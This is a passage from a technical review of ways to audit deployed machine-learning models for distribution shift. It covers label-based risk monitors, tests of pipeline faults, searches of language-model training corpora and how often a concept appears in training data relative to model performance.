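| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40% | 37% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89% | 97% | 11% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron without needing the training data. The domain classifier, which uses only the inputs, was the best method with 50 heart disease records but almost useless on CIFAR-10.1, where the photographs had changed very little. D3M's results were erratic. On the heart disease data, its detection rate fell from 38% with 10 records to 25% with 20, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 33 percentage points.

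Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to train a model on patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on patients from each later half-year. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients from other age groups, performance fell clearly and all the methods detected it, so D3M's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms when the shift was harmless.

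Both D3M and the suitability filter go beyond a pure input audit because they use the model's outputs. The suitability filter needs the model's class scores, not just its decisions, and D3M requires the provider to build the model with the special last layer. Neither solves the problem of the two clinics, because the model produces the same outputs for both clinics and any check based on those outputs gives the same result.

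### Adding a few true labels

A few labels are enough to tell the clinics apart. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many predicted by a second model, such as a larger and more accurate one.

The estimate of the deployed model's error is

ηA + (B − ηC)

where A is its error on the unlabelled records, judged by the predicted labels. B is its error on the labelled records, judged by the true labels, and C is its error on those same records judged by the predicted labels. The difference between B and C corrects for mistakes in the predicted labels. The number η sets how much weight the predicted labels get, and at zero the method uses only true labels.

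Suppose η is 1, A is 12%, B is 18% and C is 13%. The predicted labels understate the error by about five points, so the estimate is 12 + (18 − 13) = 17%. At the south clinic, the second model might share the first one's mistake and agree with it about everyone. Then A and C are both 0 but B is 100%, so the estimate is 100%.

The estimate is correct on average, no matter how bad the second model is. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, so the monitor can raise an alarm sooner. It does so when a lower limit on the error since release exceeds an upper limit on the original error plus a tolerance. The limits are anytime-valid, like the tests in the previous section.

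The labelled records in each round must be a random sample of current records. If a hospital learns the outcome only for patients who come back, its labels describe those patients and the guarantee doesn't hold for the rest. Rare outcomes are another difficulty. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that too few labelled lung cancer patients had the outcome of interest to justify clearing many people without human review.

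#### How much sooner the alarm comes

In the experiments, each round had one true label and 15 unlabelled records. Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm rate of up to 25%, much higher than the 5% an auditor might choose.

They first added increasing noise to an image classifier's input photographs. The error passed the permitted level in round 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about round 760, and a monitor with only true labels did so at about round 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The predicted labels therefore saved about 40 true labels out of 800.

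They also monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as the questions became harder. Its error passed the limit in round 280. The combined monitor reacted at about round 500, compared with 530 when it used only true labels. When GPT-4.1 supplied the predicted labels, it reacted at about round 450 on average. That cuts the delay after the limit to about 170 rounds, from about 250 with only true labels, so a better second model can help substantially.

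The definition of harm causes part of the delay. Zhang and colleagues call a shift harmful when the average error over all rounds since release exceeds the original error by more than the tolerance. Suppose the original error is 10%, the tolerance is five points, and the error jumps to 30% after 1,000 rounds at 10%. The average takes another 333 rounds to pass 15%, even if the monitor measures it perfectly. If the jump comes after 10,000 rounds instead, the average takes another 3,333. To detect harm to current patients sooner, a hospital should also monitor the error over a recent period.

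### A changed population or a broken pipeline

The hospital still has to decide what to repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that two causes can change the inputs in the same way but affect the model differently. Its main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because people use the service less, and those people are more likely to cancel. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users to their listening history and enters zero, which doesn't affect whether they plan to cancel.

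Two methods for estimating performance without new labels each assume a different cause for the change in inputs. Importance weighting gives more weight to old users with low activity, which is right if the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and reuses the old label, which is right if only the way data is recorded has changed. Leest and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the model's real F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false positives.

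| What changed | Assuming no loss | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When it was wrong, the estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

#### Re-creating both changes

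Their solution is to reproduce both changes on old records, for which the right answers are available:

1. Use the pipeline's own records to find what has broken. For example, a log may show that a table join failed for 30% of users.
2. Cause the same fault in the old records, at the same rate, and fill in the missing values as the live software does.
3. Reweight the old records to match the new population, using only columns that the fault didn't affect.
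4. Run the model on the result and compare its predictions with the known answers.

Repeating the test without one of the faults shows how much a repair would help, which depends on the mix of users. Suppose a fault lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 70% for heavy listeners and leaves it at 80% for light ones. If the two groups are equally common, the repair would raise overall accuracy from 75% to 85%. If 80% of users are now light listeners, it would raise overall accuracy only from 78% to 82%.

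The method requires logs that identify each fault. It also assumes that the columns used for reweighting capture the relevant change in the population. If people with the same recorded characteristics have become more likely to cancel, the old answers are no longer reliable.

Leest and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated faults to real data. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score (on a 0–100 scale) when values were missing.

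| Data | Assuming no loss | Importance weighting | Both changes re-created |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift (12 prediction tasks) | 4.81 | 3.99 | 2.63 |
| Subscription cancellations | 11.21 | 9.87 | 6.84 |
| Loan defaults | 2.90 | 3.45 | 3.39 |

Re-creating both changes usually gave the best estimate, but not for loan defaults, and the average error on cancellations was still large, at almost seven points. In these tests, the researchers also specified which faults were present. In a separate test with four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate when the researchers specified only some of them.

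A twelve-week simulation shows how an auditor could use the results. The researchers added five faults to the subscription data, where labels arrive after 37 days. In week 6, the software failed to match a substantial share of users to their profiles, but fixing this would hardly have improved the model, and correcting the payment categories would have helped most. In week 9, the best repair was to correct the currency units, though a test on the old population suggested that this would do slight harm. By week 12, restoring the out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score.

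The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but it was not the simulated faults. Someone monitoring the real service would have had to wait for the labels to discover the fall.

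## Language models with undisclosed or very large training sets

The checks described so far need a reference sample that represents one training distribution. An auditor usually can't get such a sample for a large language model, because most developers keep their training data secret and the model learns from trillions of words in several stages.

The Allen Institute for AI is an exception because it publishes the training data of its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages and gives the amount of data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

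| Stage | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, including web pages and academic papers |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens chosen to improve maths, code and question answering |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, including very long documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good answers |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers |
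| Reinforcement learning | Its own answers, with a score for each |

The training data has a different distribution at each of these stages. A competition maths problem could be rare in pretraining but typical of reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model learns from answers it writes during training, so nobody could have collected them beforehand. The developers also took their 6 trillion pretraining tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and used some documents more than once, so the number of times a document appears in the pool doesn't show how often the model saw it.

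Long prompts almost never appear verbatim in the training data. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a public training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for strings from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after it. They found that 5% of two-token strings and 98% of ten-token strings were missing from the corpus, and the longest match was 66 tokens. A check that flagged every prompt missing from the corpus would therefore flag nearly every prompt longer than a sentence.

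An auditor who used the Pile's held-out data as a baseline would get the wrong idea of how much overlap with the training set is normal. Merrill and colleagues found that 2.4% of the 1,000-token documents they drew from the held-out data appeared in full in the training set.

### How to search a corpus

Reading trillions of tokens for each query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array instead, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the text "the cat saw the dog", it looks like this:

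| Position | Text from there on |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat saw the dog |
| 5 | dog |
| 3 | saw the dog |
| 1 | the cat saw the dog |
| 4 | the dog |

In the index, all the places where a phrase occurs are next to each other, so the software only has to find the first and the last. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes about 40 halvings for 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram counts a phrase's occurrences in a corpus of that size in less than 20 milliseconds on average, but the index takes up 10 terabytes.

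Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text, which let them cover 46 terabytes. Searches are slower, taking up to 25 seconds for a string of 1,000 characters. The researchers used the tool to look for test questions that had leaked into web text. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared in the corpus. An auditor could calculate the same share for a prompt.

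Exact search misses a sentence if a single word is different. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents software that also finds near matches. It lists words similar to the first word of the query, then adds one word at a time and drops any combination that never occurs in the corpus. The researchers searched 1.4 trillion tokens for 2,564 test questions. Exact matching flagged 338, and the new method flagged 36 more, 29 of which the researchers judged to be real matches after reading them. For example, one question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contained the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution. The method compares word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

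*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the training data for text from a model's answers instead of its inputs. It finds the longest passages that appear there word for word, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows the user the documents they occur in, all in about 4.5 seconds per answer. The search covers all 4.6 trillion tokens that one OLMo 2 model was trained on, including those from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which make up less than 0.04% of the total. An auditor who wants to know whether a prompt resembles the fine-tuning examples should count matches in those examples separately, because matches in pretraining text will otherwise far outnumber them.

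### What a match shows

An exact match shows that the string is in the corpus, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the document caused the model's answer or supports it. Finding no match shows even less. Nik Khah (2026) points out in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* that a different quotation mark or line break is enough to hide a copy, so the count is a minimum. A search for a 140-word paragraph typically returns zero matches, even if the paragraph comes from a famous novel. A broken index also returns zero, so Nik Khah starts each batch of searches with a sentence that is certainly in the corpus, the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*.

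Even a correct count of a sentence's copies in the training data is a poor predictor of how well the model handles that sentence. Nik Khah looked up 747 sentences from six novels in the training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. If repetition helps, the family with more copies of a sentence in its training data should predict it better. Among sentences from the same book, the correlation was in the expected direction but only −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation. Merrill and colleagues had found that models predict frequent strings better, but they compared different strings, and common phrases may simply be easier to predict. In Nik Khah's tests, only lines with more than about 1,000 copies showed a strong effect, and because those lines are famous, the effects of repetition and fame can't be separated.

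Results also depend on how the auditor writes the query. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) searched for academic papers by title and first author, and the average count fell sharply when the researchers changed the format. The paper concludes that such counts don't reliably measure how common something is in the training data. For code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly on snippets of more than 15 tokens with renamed variables.

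Sometimes the searchable corpus differs from the model's training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) uses the Dolma corpus as a stand-in for OLMo 2's training data and describes the resulting rates as approximate. The error could be large for exact sentences, because the counts in Nik Khah's two corpora had a correlation of only 0.15.

### Does frequency predict performance?

Researchers have had more success counting facts and concepts than strings. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested language models on arithmetic problems in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the 10% of terms most common in the pretraining data than for the rarest 10%. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed that models answer a factual question better when more of their training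 documents mention the things the question is about.

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) later confirmed the pattern for facts in small models with public training data. It counted the training documents that answer each question, using another language model to discard accidental matches. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The smallest models didn't show this, but they got fewer than 1% of the questions exactly right, which left few correct answers to compare.

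The pattern is weaker when the model can read a relevant document before answering. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) tested Mixtral, a 2023 model, on facts of varying frequency.

| Facts | Correct from memory | Correct with ten retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Medium | 38.4% | 69.2% |
| Rare | 16.2% | 56.8% |

Frequency can also affect tasks that need no factual knowledge. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). This is a problem for an input audit, because both encoded messages look like gibberish and only the decoded answers differ in how likely they are. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had predicted that the probability of the answer would matter more than that of the input. OpenAI's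 o1, an early model trained to reason step by step, did better overall but still had more trouble with unlikely text, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024).

#### Models of images and text

CLIP models learn from captioned images and can then classify new images. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Performance on a concept rose linearly as its frequency rose exponentially. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 images of a concept adds five points of accuracy, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another five. The trend held after the researchers removed the training images most similar to the test images. But they averaged the results over groups of concepts, so the trend doesn't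 show how well frequency predicts the result for a single image.

Images usually contain several things, and a combination can be new even if its parts are common. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test images whose objects all appeared in the training data, but never together. CLIP did nearly as well on these as on familiar combinations. Its performance followed the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies,

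f = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000, so the rare object lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary average, which is about 500,000.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less comforting result. They measured how often two words appear in the same caption, compared with what chance would predict:

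PMI = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Qu and Xie generated images of 200,000 pairs of objects. CLIP was 14 percentage points less accurate on the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest, and a much larger version did only slightly better. The two studies probably differ because Wiedemer and colleagues used ordinary photographs, which contain few very unusual pairs. An auditor who counts each object separately would miss the problem that Qu and Xie found, just as tests on single columns miss changes in how columns vary together.

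Developers can weaken the link between frequency and performance. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) sampled rare concepts more often when training a CLIP model. The model did better on those concepts than one trained on twice as many samples in total. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer sampled the data as well as what was in it.

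### When the training data are secret

Without the training data, researchers estimate frequency from other text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) counted the web documents supporting each of two conflicting accounts, and models recalled the rarer account more often when more documents supported it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used word counts from Google Books. These substitutes are more reasonable for concepts than for exact sentences, because Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies correlated strongly across very different image collections.

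A company that uses a chatbot can also compare its current prompts with the questions in an evaluation set or with its own earlier prompts. Software first turns each text into an embedding, a learned representation in which texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The company can then run a two-sample test on the embeddings or measure the distance from each current prompt to its nearest neighbour in the comparison set.

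Suppose a law firm tests a chatbot on 400 questions about contracts, and it gets 92% right. A year later, a fifth of the staff's prompts are about immigration. Comparing these prompts with the evaluation set would show that the test behind the 92% included no immigration questions. Comparing them with earlier prompts would show when the change began, but it would show no change if the staff had asked about immigration from the first day.

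Neither comparison tests whether the prompts are consistent with the training data. The model may have learned from millions of pages about immigration law and very few contracts like the firm's. The provider could also replace the model with one trained on different data, and neither comparison would detect this because the prompts wouldn't have changed. The firm should record an alarm as "unlike our evaluation set" or "unlike last year's prompts", not as "out-of-distribution".

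Like other learned representations, embeddings can leave out the detail that matters. Yoneda and colleagues describe this kind of search as finding only texts on broadly similar topics. "Can I end this lease early?" and "Can my landlord end this lease early?" may get nearly the same embeddings, although their answers differ.

### Do evaluation prompts resemble real ones?

An evaluation set is a useful reference only if the model's score on it helps predict how the model performs in real use. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that a set made entirely of polished expert questions will miss important failures, because real users write messily and don't always make clear what they want. It therefore mixes real prompts with expert and synthetic ones, and aims to keep 65% of the set the same from one evaluation to the next. An auditor who tracks prompts over time should compare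 them with that fixed part, because otherwise an update to the test could look like a change in the users. However, the test sets are kept secret so that developers can't train for them, which means a customer can't check whether the questions resemble its own.

Well-known tests of chatbots get their prompts in very different ways, as *Prosa* (2026) describes.

| Test | Source of prompts |
|---|---|
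| MT-Bench | 80 conversations written by experts |
| MultiChallenge | Synthetic conversations edited by people |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 prompts from users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots |
| Prosa | Real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese |

Prompts from real users may not be representative of those a particular deployed model receives. For example, people who visit a site to compare chatbots may ask harder or stranger questions than a law firm's staff. *BenchBrowser* (2026) searches an index of test questions for those that match a need the user describes. The firm could use a tool like this to check whether a test has any immigration questions before relying on its score.

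Even questions on the right subject can give too high a score. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded standard test questions and concluded that the usual wording overstates models' ability but ranks them reasonably well. The firm could therefore use such a test to choose between two models, but not to predict how many mistakes the chosen one will make. Another problem is that test questions may have leaked into the training data. Xu and colleagues found that up to 40% of the entries in SQuAD, a reading test, were contaminated, meaning that much of their text also appeared in the web text they searched.

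### Does broad training make the check obsolete?

One could argue that a model trained on most of the public internet no longer needs an input audit. Almost every long prompt is new, and models answer many of them well, so newness alone is a weak warning sign. CLIP's success with new combinations of familiar objects supports this view. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) also supports it, finding that models rely on the frequencies in their training data for factual questions but generalise more when they translate.

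The evidence about rare facts and odd pairs supports the opposite conclusion, but it comes from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the gaps may be far smaller now. Outsiders can't repeat the counts on the leading models because their training data are secret. For a general-purpose chatbot, comparing prompts with the training data is therefore usually impossible, and where it is possible, comparing strings is of little use. An auditor would learn more by having experts grade a random sample of the chatbot's answers.

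The check still makes sense for a model that a company has fine-tuned for a narrow task. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a language model on 8,000 letters about car accidents to sort new claims. Those letters are a proper reference sample, and the insurer doesn't need the provider's help because it has both the letters and the new claims. If a storm brings in hundreds of claims about roofs, the methods from earlier sections can detect the change.

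It is less clear how much an alarm should worry the insurer, because the original model may have learned enough about roofs to perform well anyway. Fine-tuning can have narrow effects. When Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of unrelated objects onto photographs, CLIP's accuracy was up to 10 percentage points lower for unusual pairs. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs cut the gap to one point, but barely helped with the generated images in their other test.

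The number of examples per category matters too. *AstroConcepts* (2026) reports on classifiers that assign subject labels to astrophysics papers. One, SciBERT, had an F1 score of 0.193 on labels with more than 500 training examples and 0.023 on those with fewer than 50. Scores were highest for labels in between, so more examples didn't always help. The insurer therefore has a reason besides statistical power to count its letters for each type of claim, because the model can still perform poorly on a type with only a few examples even if it passes an input check.

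The fine-tuning sample also can't show what the original model had already learned. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over to a new context only if the model had already seen a little of that context in pretraining. Two insurers could fine-tune different models on the same 8,000 letters and get the same alarm about the same roofs, even though only one of the models still sorts the claims correctly.
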